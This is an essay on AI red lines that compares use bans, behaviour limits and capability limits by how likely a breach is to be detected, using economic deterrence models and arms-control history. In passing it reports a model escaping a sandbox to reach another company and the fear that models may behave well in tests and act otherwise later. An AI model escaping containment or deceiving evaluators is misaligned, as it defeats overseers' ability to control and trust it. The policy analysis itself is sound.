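# Why bans on visible uses of AI are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities inside labs

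## What do AI red lines forbid, and who could see a breach?

In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition meant to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it. Most rules about AI instead allow a use on certain conditions. For example, a hospital may use a diagnostic model if a doctor signs off and somebody keeps records. A red line might forbid police to scan the faces of a crowd, however many suspects they would find, or forbid a company to build a model that can copy itself at will, however well it would sell. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and some heads of government have proposed several dozen red lines. Legislators have enacted a few, including the prohibited uses in the European Union's AI Act.

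A rule against scanning crowds and a rule against a model's hidden abilities differ greatly in who could discover a breach, though they look similar on paper. That difference may explain which rules last once people can gain by breaking them.

### Three ways to write a prohibition

A *use ban* forbids people from putting AI to a certain use, such as live facial recognition in public. That ban binds the police and doesn't limit what the software is able to do. A *behaviour limit* forbids an AI system from doing a certain thing, such as breaking into a computer network, even when that would help with a legitimate request. A *capability limit* forbids building or keeping a model that is able to do a certain thing, such as walking an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, whether or not the model ever does it.

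Most writing on AI red lines covers only limits on use and limits on behaviour. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council divide red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours, and they expect the two to be enforced differently. Rules on use would typically be enforced through penalties after the fact, as most rules on human conduct are. Rules on behaviour might also need design requirements that developers meet beforehand. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site, makes the same division and applies both kinds of rule to mass surveillance. A rule on use forbids anyone to deploy a system for mass surveillance, even if the system is capable of it. A rule on behaviour requires the system to be unable to do it by design, even on request. Whether a system is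 able to do something is a question of capability, so the two-way division blurs here. An ordinary user can't tell a model that always refuses from one that lacks the ability, but a thief who copies the model that refuses can train the refusals away.

The rule against self-copying shows how much depends on wording. The worry is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. All three versions of the rule have been published.

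A red line against AI systems copying themselves can be written as a use ban, a behaviour limit or a capability limit. Participants at the Athens Roundtable, a meeting of experts in London in December 2025, proposed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them, and to large cloud computing and financial services, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. This is a use ban, and it binds the people who set the permissions. The World Economic Forum piece ​sets a behaviour limit, saying that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets a capability limit, saying that no AI system "should be able to" copy itself without human approval.

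An inspector would check these three red lines in different ways. For the first, the inspector looks at which accounts and permissions the company gave the model. Records of these exist, and the cloud provider holds some of them. For the second, the inspector looks for a copy of the model running where nobody put one. For the third, a model may already be in breach while it sits idle on a company's server, and the only way to find out is to test it. Testing requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out everything the model can do. If a tester fails to bring out an ability, the model may still have it.

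A breach can be an event or a hidden state. An event happens at a particular time and place and often affects someone directly, as when a camera matches a face or a stranger's server starts behaving oddly. A state is a fact about what a model could do. One incident from July 2026 involved both. OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen US state attorneys general followed up with demands to preserve evidence, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The escape was an event that affected another company, but the ability behind it was a state that existed before the escape, when no outsider had reason to notice it.

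Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September that AI that escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful". He was inferring an AI's capability from an event. An escape proves that the AI is able to escape, but a year without escapes proves rather little about whether it could.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The Beijing statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Twenty-four experts signed it in March 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. It has five lines:

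- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people expressly approve and take part.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
- None should be able to keep its designers or regulators consistently mistaken about whether it would, or could, cross the other four.

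Three of the five red lines are capability limits, because they restrict what a system is able to do. The line on power-seeking is a behaviour limit. The weapons line could be read as either kind, because it concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. The line on deception differs from the others and is possibly the most important for enforcement, because regulators can't rely on tests for the other four if a model can fool those tests.

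The signatories knew that checking would be hard. They asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Compute is a proxy, something measurable that a rule limits in place of the capability that matters. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, repeats that demand and says the proof should go to domestic authorities. The post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* considers whether developers could prove this for today's large language models and concludes that "probably they cannot". The models' inner workings are too opaque for high-confidence claims,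 and people keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is broader and more political. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign, which they launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed the call, which urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers give ten examples of possible red lines, but the campaign doesn't endorse any particular one. Six of the examples concern uses, such as nuclear command, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and four concern what the organisers call behaviours.

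Those four examples are all rules for developers, but they prohibit different acts. The weapons example prohibits the *deployment* of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction. The cyber example prohibits the uncontrolled *release* of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The self-copying example prohibits both *development* and deployment, and the example about systems that nobody can switch off prohibits only development. Under the first two, a company could train the forbidden model and keep it for its own work. Using a model before or without public release is called internal deployment, and a drafter would have to say whether it counts. Under the other two, the breach occurs in training, before anyone outside the company has used the model. The wordings that an outsider could check most easily are therefore the ones that don't limit what a lab can build.

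### Where the request stands

With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement. The organisers' timetable was less ambitious than the text of the Call. They hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a document defining the lines, and that by December a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would invite or launch negotiations. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed to the Geneva meeting for far-reaching controls, as Global Issues reported in *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). Two months later Türk asked the Human Rights Council, "where is the action?"

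The closest governments have come to agreeing on red lines is a statement of 21 September, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but none are from the United States or China. They want UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, but they list no prohibitions. Three days later CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organised the Global Call, welcomed the statement in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They asked governments to go further and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, until it is safe. They also objected that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

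In November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), released by the Prime Minister of Canada, promises a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. It sets no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. On 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they do, they could finish almost eleven months after the Call's deadline.

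Even if use bans are easier to enforce, they may not be easier to agree on. *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, the day after that request, Guterres repeated his call for states to start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would be a use ban, but the UN's existing discussions of these weapons have not yet led to negotiations on a binding text.

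### What it takes to catch a breach

*Observability* is how likely an outsider is to notice a breach without the rule-breaker's help. *Verifiability* is whether somebody can prove the breach to a court, regulator or treaty partner, rather than merely suspect it. A drone strike, for example, is easy to observe, but outsiders can't prove that it broke a rule against killing without meaningful human control. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable pointed out how hard it would be to tell whether a human had weighed the decision or merely rubber-stamped what the machine proposed.

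Vague wording also makes red lines harder to verify. The post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares two of the Beijing lines, on power-seeking and self-copying. People could reasonably disagree about whether a system that gathers extra computing power to finish a harmless task is seeking power. Self-copying is easier to test for because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Advice on weapons is closer to power-seeking in difficulty, since what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends, as Russell and the other World Economic Forum contributors concede.

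*Verification cost* is what it takes to check compliance: the money, the secrets exposed to the inspector, and the errors that remain. For AI, the money may matter least. An inspector who examines a model closely may see its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a rival could copy. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong therefore wants scientists to develop independent checks that expose neither weights nor trade secrets. The errors are harder to fix by agreement. If a model can behave well in tests and pursue something else afterwards, as the Athens participants feared, passing a test is weak evidence of compliance, however little the test costs.

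*Competitive pressure* is the gain from breaking a rule, or the loss from keeping it while rivals do not. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that competition can lead companies not to prioritise safety, and describes their tests for dangerous capabilities as voluntary and without standard coordination. States face this pressure too, and the Athens participants expected both governments and companies to cite the race with China as grounds for an exemption. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of major AI firms going to the UN in September 2026 and asking it to regulate them. The request makes sense if each firm would lose by holding back alone, but it also carries fairly little risk for them because the UN cannot easily act.

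None of the lists sorts its lines by who would notice a breach. Sorting them that way takes some guesswork about incentives, but the result is roughly this:

| What the line forbids | Event or state? | Who would notice first | Who gains from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police matching faces live in public (use ban) | Event: a camera matches a face | People whom officers stop; local reporters | Police forces |
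| Using AI to pose as a human (use ban) | Event: a call or conversation | The person deceived, perhaps too late | Fraudsters; firms selling persuasion |
| Killing without meaningful human control (use ban) | Event, but the lack of control is hidden | Survivors see the strike; only the military knows who decided | Armed forces that want speed |
| Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI (use ban) | State: an arrangement inside a command system | Officers and engineers who work on it | Nuclear states afraid of reacting too slowly |
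| An AI system breaking into computers (behaviour limit) | Event: an intrusion | The computers' owner | Criminals and spies, if they directed it |
| An AI system copying itself without approval (behaviour limit) | Event: a copy starts running | The developer or a cloud provider | Developers who save on supervision |
| Keeping a model that gives weapon-makers large uplift (capability limit) | State | The developer's own testers | The developer, whose model is better at biology and chemistry |
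| Building a model able to improve itself without approval (capability limit) | State, reached by degrees | The developer's researchers | The developer, ahead of its rivals |

The kind of rule is only a rough guide to how easily a breach can be seen. A breach of the nuclear line, which is a use ban, could stay secret for years, while the victim of a break-in, which a behaviour limit forbids, may well notice before the developer does. Whether the breach affects anyone outside the organisation that commits it seems to matter more. By that measure, breaches of the two capability limits are the hardest to see, because the first people to know of one work for the company that gains from it.

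### The thesis in three premises

The case for expecting bans on visible uses to outlast limits on capabilities inside labs rests on three premises.

1. **Bans hold when somebody is likely to catch a breach.** A company or police force tempted to break a rule weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is close to zero, even an enormous fine deters little. Against this, some bans may hold because hardly anyone wants to break them.
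2. **Public deployments are easy to see.** They touch people who can complain, sue or call a newspaper. But a camera on a pole looks the same whether or not the software behind it is matching faces.
3. **Capabilities inside a lab are not easy to see.** Only a test reveals them, and the company controls the model, the computers and usually the test. On the other hand, labs have employees who may talk, and their models sometimes get out.

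The sections that follow test each premise, beginning with the first.

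## Why does the chance of being caught decide whether a ban survives competition?

The idea that bans hold when breaches are likely to be caught comes from the economics of crime. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Gary Becker (1992) traced his thinking about crime to a parking decision in the 1960s. He was driving to a student's oral exam, running late, and could either pay for a car park or risk a ticket on the street. He weighed the price of the car park against the size of the fine and the likelihood of getting one, then parked on the street and did not get a ticket.

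Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, built a general theory on that calculation. People break a rule if they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. For somebody who cares only about the average result, a penalty deters when

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a company could earn $50 million from a forbidden use of AI, and the fine is $200 million. The fine deters if the company's chance of having to pay it is above 25%. If the chance is only 1%, the fine would have to be above $5 billion to deter the company.

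Enormous fines can make up for poor detection only up to a point, because a fine can't take more than a company owns. Larger fines are attractive because, as Becker pointed out, they cost the public almost nothing, while detectives and courts cost money. But he also noted a common view among people with experience of the courts that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. The early studies he cites, of seven serious crimes in the United States, mostly supported this view. However, those crimes included burglary and car theft, and a company with a legal department may respond differently.

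### When the only penalty is the end of the deal

Becker's condition assumes a state that can impose a fine. Countries that agree to hold back on AI have no such authority above them, and neither do companies that hold back voluntarily. If one cheats, the others can respond by no longer holding back.

Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, but each could gain by secretly undercutting the rest. A cartel harms the public and an AI red line is supposed to protect it, but both create the same temptation to cheat. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler took it as an axiom that people must enforce any agreement that its members would gain by breaking, and argued that enforcement is mostly a matter of detection. Once rivals discover a secret price cut, they match it and the advantage disappears.

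Stigler expected a cartel with poor detection either to set prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating, or to confine itself to the parts of the market it can police. By analogy, governments that can't see inside one another's labs should end up with either weak limits or limits on conduct they can see.

Stigler also calculated how the chance of discovery rises with the number of people a breach touches. If each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1% chance of letting a rival know, a discount for 100 customers reaches a rival with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For 1,000 customers, the probability is 99.996%. A police force that scans a crowd is much like the firm with 1,000 customers, while a lab that trains a forbidden model has only employees who might reveal it, because the model has no customers yet. The comparison with the police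 holds only if each person in the crowd has some chance of noticing the breach, which they don't if they can't see that their faces are being matched.

*Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) gives a later, formal version of the argument in which cheating sometimes goes undetected. Two rivals compete over repeated periods. While both comply, each earns *c* per period. A rival that cheats alone earns *d* in that period. If the other rival finds out, both stop complying and each earns *n* in every later period. Cheating alone earns the most and mutual noncompliance the least, so *d* > *c* > *n*. The chance of detection is *p*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today.

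A party that always complies gets *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + …, which adds up to *c*/(1 − δ). A party that cheats once gets *d* now. From the next period on, it gets *n* for ever with probability *p*, and *c* for ever with probability 1 − *p*. Complying is at least as good if

*c*/(1 − δ) ≥ *d* + δ[*p* × *n*/(1 − δ) + (1 − *p*) × *c*/(1 − δ)].

Collecting terms gives

*p* × δ(*c* − *n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *d* − *c*.

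This is Becker's condition again. The gain from the breach is *d* − *c*, and the penalty is the value of all the future restraint that the cheat stands to lose. Dividing by that penalty gives the lowest chance of detection at which restraint holds:

*p* ≥ (*d* − *c*)(1 − δ) / (δ(*c* − *n*)).

If *c* = 10, *d* = 16, *n* = 6 and δ = 0.8, a party that cheats gains 6 once. If the ban then collapses, it loses 4 in every later period, which is equivalent to losing 16 today. Restraint therefore holds if *p*, the chance of being caught, is at least 6/16, or 0.375. Surveillance can be far from perfect, but if the parties catch only one breach in three, each does better by cheating.

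### A lead that might be permanent

Suppose *d* rises to 30 and the other values stay the same. A party then gains 20 by cheating and still loses 16 if the agreement collapses, so the formula gives *p* ≥ 1.25. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, even a party certain of being caught would cheat, and no amount of monitoring can sustain the agreement.

If the parties cared more about the future, with δ = 0.85 instead of 0.8, a detection rate of 88% would be enough. But a race for a permanent lead is worse than the example suggests, because discovery wouldn't push a cheat with an unassailable lead back to 6 per period. If the lead were worth 14 per period forever, its total value at δ = 0.8 would be 70, compared with 50 for restraint, and discovering the breach afterwards wouldn't change that. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on building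 treaty limits into AI chips, therefore compares agreements by how much defecting first would raise a party's chance of winning, and considers the agreement with the smallest rise the most stable.

It is disputed whether winning an AI race would be worth that much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, ends with a payoff table in which a country gets 3 from racing alone (*d*) and 5 from a mutual pause (*c*). When *d* is below *c*, nobody has a reason to cheat, so the required *p* is zero. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause together than race, and races only because it fears the other will. Verification would then be needed more to reassure the parties than to deter them, and it could work even if it were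 far from perfect.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and the winner takes most of the prize, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful, in which case both pause out of self-interest. Between these two cases, a mutual pause is stable only if each state trusts the other to keep it. The chance of detection therefore matters most when cheating is tempting but would not decide the outcome permanently. Each state's choice also depends on what its leaders believe about the danger, and two governments may believe different things.

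### When discovery comes too late

Detecting breaches late can be nearly as useless as not detecting them at all. Overgaard and Møllgaard also cover the case in which rivals always discover a breach, but only after a delay. In the example with *d* = 16, complying is worth 50 in total, while cheating is worth 40 if the rival reacts in the next period. One extra period of delay raises the value of cheating to 48, which is still less than complying. Two extra periods raise it to 54.4, so the agreement fails even though every breach is discovered.

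For AI companies, the delay includes the time between building a model and releasing it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Each firm sees the other's newest model only when it is released, a fixed time after completion. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead before its rival responds.

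If the danger is low, the firms won't keep to the pace of safety research, however short the delay in disclosure. At intermediate danger they can, if the delay is below a certain limit. At high danger they can whatever the delay, because racing is too risky even for a firm that isn't caught. Prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee restraint, since both firms racing is also a stable outcome at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model brings neither profit nor risk until its release. In practice a lab might use it to speed up its own research, which would presumably make secrecy more attractive than in their model.

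Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long one country would have to respond if another secretly broke their joint pause. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started when the pause began. The supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so secret work that starts later goes faster. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the work started after one year of pausing, and 5.7 months if it started after two. By then, inspectors would have less than half the original time to find a breach, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

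With the payoffs Gan chose for illustration, a 32% chance of discovery within that window is enough to deter cheating. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That is a poor safeguard if a single success could be catastrophic, so a treaty meant to prevent breaches rather than just make them unprofitable would need far more monitoring.

When countries have equal capabilities, one that cheats by secretly advancing immediately takes the lead. If any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating.

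The threat to retaliate must also be believable. In Gan's background scenario, an all-out race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, against 2.3% for a three-year pause that both sides keep, so a leader who discovered a breach early in the pause would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower would know this, and monitoring would not deter it from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough that the leader would restart it. Extreme danger can therefore give countries a reason to agree on a ban while also weakening the penalty meant to enforce it.

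### False alarms

Restraint can also end when nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces or when customers buy less. The members agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete at full strength for a fixed time and then return to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats and everybody knows it, yet price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can't ignore low prices, because then cheating would go unpunished.

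False alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a party has less to lose by cheating if the agreement will probably collapse soon anyway. To add them to the running example, let *q* be the chance, in each period, that a false alarm permanently ends restraint between two honest parties, and let *p* now be the chance that restraint ends after a breach, for whatever reason. With *d* = 16, the required *p* rises from 0.375 to 0.375 + 2.5*q*. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises it to 0.5, and above 25% no agreement can hold.

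Repeated observation helps separate cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains this with a gambler who suspects a loaded die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when chance alone would give about 15, is weak evidence, since a fair die would produce at least that many losses about one time in twelve. Losing 400 out of 1,000 leaves no real doubt that the die is loaded. But labs release few major models, so when a rival's new model is unexpectedly good, there are few earlier releases to help show whether the rival ran a forbidden training project or had a clever idea.

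The firms in Green and Porter's model limit the damage by eventually returning to restraint. Two AI powers could do the same only if neither gained a lasting lead in the meantime.

### Breaches that rivals can see but can't prove

Oliver Hart and other economists built the theory of incomplete contracts partly on the difference between observing a breach and verifying it. An employer may know that an employee's work is careless, but a contract that docks pay for carelessness is worth little if no court can measure it.

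A fine requires proof. Becker defined *p* as the chance of conviction, which depends on both noticing a breach and proving it. If a regulator notices half of all breaches and can prove a fifth of those, *p* is 10%, and a $200 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $20 million. Rivals, however, can retaliate based on what they see, or think they see, so an informal understanding between two labs might survive where a law would fail.

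It would also be easy to abuse. Outsiders can't tell whether a party left because the other cheated or because it already wanted to leave and needed an excuse. Stigler expected price-cutters to claim innocence or blame a disobedient subordinate, and buyers to invent discounts to see how sellers would react. Labs and governments could use similar tactics.

According to the theory, when a contract can't be enforced against hidden behaviour, it may help to give somebody control of an asset instead, because an owner can refuse access without proving anything. A regulator has that kind of control if a lab needs its permission before a large training run. The regulator doesn't have to prove afterwards that the model was dangerous, but it does have to know that the run is taking place.

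### What verification is worth

Better detection could resolve most of these difficulties, but the parties will accept the burden of verification only if the ban's value to them outweighs it.

In the running example, restraint brings each party 10 per period instead of 6, but the parties can't spend the full difference of 4 on inspection if they pay in every period while the agreement lasts. Each unit spent on inspection makes the agreement less valuable, so a party loses less if it ends. If inspection costs each party 1 per period, the required chance of detection rises from 0.375 to 0.5. At 2.5 it reaches 1, and above that no inspection regime can make the agreement hold, even though both parties would still be better off with it at any price below 4.

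Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the pause between two countries. As the time left to respond shrinks, deterring a breach takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. At the cost Gan assumes, that happens after 18.9 months. At half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and at double the cost the countries never sign. These figures come from invented payoffs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes.

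Bans on visible uses have an advantage because the people affected by a forbidden use do part of the detecting, without needing to be paid or shown trade secrets. With a capability limit, somebody has to pay for nearly all the detection.

### Norms and reputation

The main objection to this reasoning is that most people keep most rules without expecting to be caught. Becker allowed for this in his theory by making the number of offences also depend on people's willingness to break the law, so education that makes them more law-abiding reduces crime without any change in policing.

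A norm of this kind lowers the cheat's payoff whether or not anyone finds out. If a bad conscience subtracts 3 from that payoff, the gain in the example with *d* = 16 falls from 6 to 3, and the required chance of detection halves to about 0.19. A norm that subtracts 6 makes detection unnecessary. With *d* = 30, however, the norm has to subtract 4 before even certain detection is enough, and 20 to prevent cheating without any detection. Norms can therefore work without detection when the temptation is small, but in a race for a lasting lead it is large. Every serious competitor also has to share the norm, since a single one that doesn't can pull ahead.

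A company that publicly promises to pause training risks its reputation only if outsiders could learn that it had continued. Reputation therefore helps less than it seems to, because it increases the penalty for being caught without making detection more likely.

The objection is stronger for states that fear the race itself. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Allan Krass, who wrote of nuclear arms control that verification can only assist a process founded on shared recognition of the danger and the political will to act on it. If all the leaders believed that winning the race would probably kill them, they would need little inspection. If they disagree about the danger, the least worried still has a reason to cheat, which gives the others a reason to inspect.

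Inside a lab, norms may work mainly by making staff willing to report violations. A researcher who thinks a forbidden project is wrong may be unable to stop it, but can tell a regulator or a reporter. A company that knows this has more reason to expect to be caught, even if outsiders can't see into the lab.

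## What did arms control limit, and what did it leave out?

Arms control is the longest-running test of whether rival states, like Stigler's cartels, limit only what they can monitor. The 1963 test ban fits that pattern well.

At the start of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. A test in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test mostly just shakes the ground, and seismologists couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and they never resolved these differences. The treaty they signed that summer bans tests in the atmosphere, in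 space and under water, but not underground, where both countries went on testing into the 1990s.

Daley treats both three and seven as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither number came from a seismologist's calculation. The science left plenty of room for disagreement. For instance, a tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavern. Opponents of a full ban assumed conditions that favoured a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be to carry out and what would happen to a country caught trying it.

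Detection has improved a great deal since then. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of 300 stations that pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. The network supports the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Better sensors removed much of the old objection to a full ban, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several governments whose ratification it needs have withheld it.

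### Counting launchers

SALT I, the first agreement to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear missiles, froze the number of launchers in 1972. A launcher was an underground silo or a tube on a submarine, and satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, so neither country had to admit inspectors. An attempt at a missile freeze in 1964 had failed, largely because the Soviets refused the extensive inspections of missile bases and space-launch sites that the Americans wanted.

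Scholars explain what changed in between differently. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, credit changes in the rockets and missiles themselves. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so American analysts struggled to tell the two programmes apart even when they could see them. By 1971, space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, while missiles had moved into silos, so analysts could easily distinguish them. The two explanations are compatible, because analysts needed satellite images to see these differences.

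A picture of a silo doesn't show how many warheads sit on the missile inside. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, in 1970, before SALT I, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. SALT I limited launchers, so both countries could keep adding warheads without violating it. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, tried to address this with a rule based on flight tests, which were visible. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The START treaty of 1991 went further by providing for on-site inspections.

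Limits on training compute could fail in the same way. Daley points out that if developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, a training run below the threshold could produce a model the threshold was meant to prevent.

### Why states turn inspectors away

States seldom let rivals inspect their weapons, even though arms races are expensive and inspections could prove a state's restraint. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles also learns how the base is laid out, which would help a rival bomb it.

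In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The chance of catching a breach has to be high enough to deter it, much as in the formula for restraint. However, the access that produces this chance mustn't reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If *t*₁ is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and *t*₂ is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow, a deal with inspections is possible only when

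*t*₁ ≤ *t*₂.

Suppose deterring cheating on an arms control deal takes a 60% chance of detection. The deal can work if inspectors can reach 60% by visiting a few isolated factories. It can't work if anything above 40% would require letting them into air-defence bases. Compromising at 50% wouldn't help, because that is too low to deter cheating and would still reveal too much to be safe. If satellites and spies can reach 60% on their own, neither side has to admit inspectors.

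If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting it was to cheat. In the earlier example of a decisive lead, even certain detection wasn't enough, because the cheat kept a full period's gain. The model's result is more hopeful because they assume that a state can do little arming before the state watching it responds.

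Between the world wars, states treated weapons differently depending on how easy they were to monitor. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have policed a limit on air forces, but Britain wanted to hide how far its military stocks had run down, which no treaty forbade. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

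Iraq kept inspectors out to protect Saddam Hussein himself. By 1996 it had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. The office that had hidden those weapons programmes also ran Saddam's security, so an inspector who examined it closely would have learned how to get at him. Saddam had reason to worry, since the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was still hiding something banned, and the United States invaded in 2003. If Coe and Vaynman are right, an AI company that refuses an inspection may likewise be protecting trade secrets without breaking any rule.

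The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on inspections that both could accept. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which could be moved at night without satellites seeing them. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final version allowed permanent monitoring at one production site in each country, along with visits to declared bases. The Soviet Union had a banned missile, the SS-20, and a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The measurements showed whether a missile was permitted and revealed little else.

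Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much the states would have saved if inspections had carried no risk, because the states had other reasons to arm.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American intelligence suspected the real cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider had the right to go in and check. Another member could have complained to the UN Security Council, but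 the Soviet Union had a veto there. Other governments had signs of a breach for 13 years but couldn't prove it until Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted the programme in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has an inspectorate. Members declare their weapons and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and inspectors visit the declared sites. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

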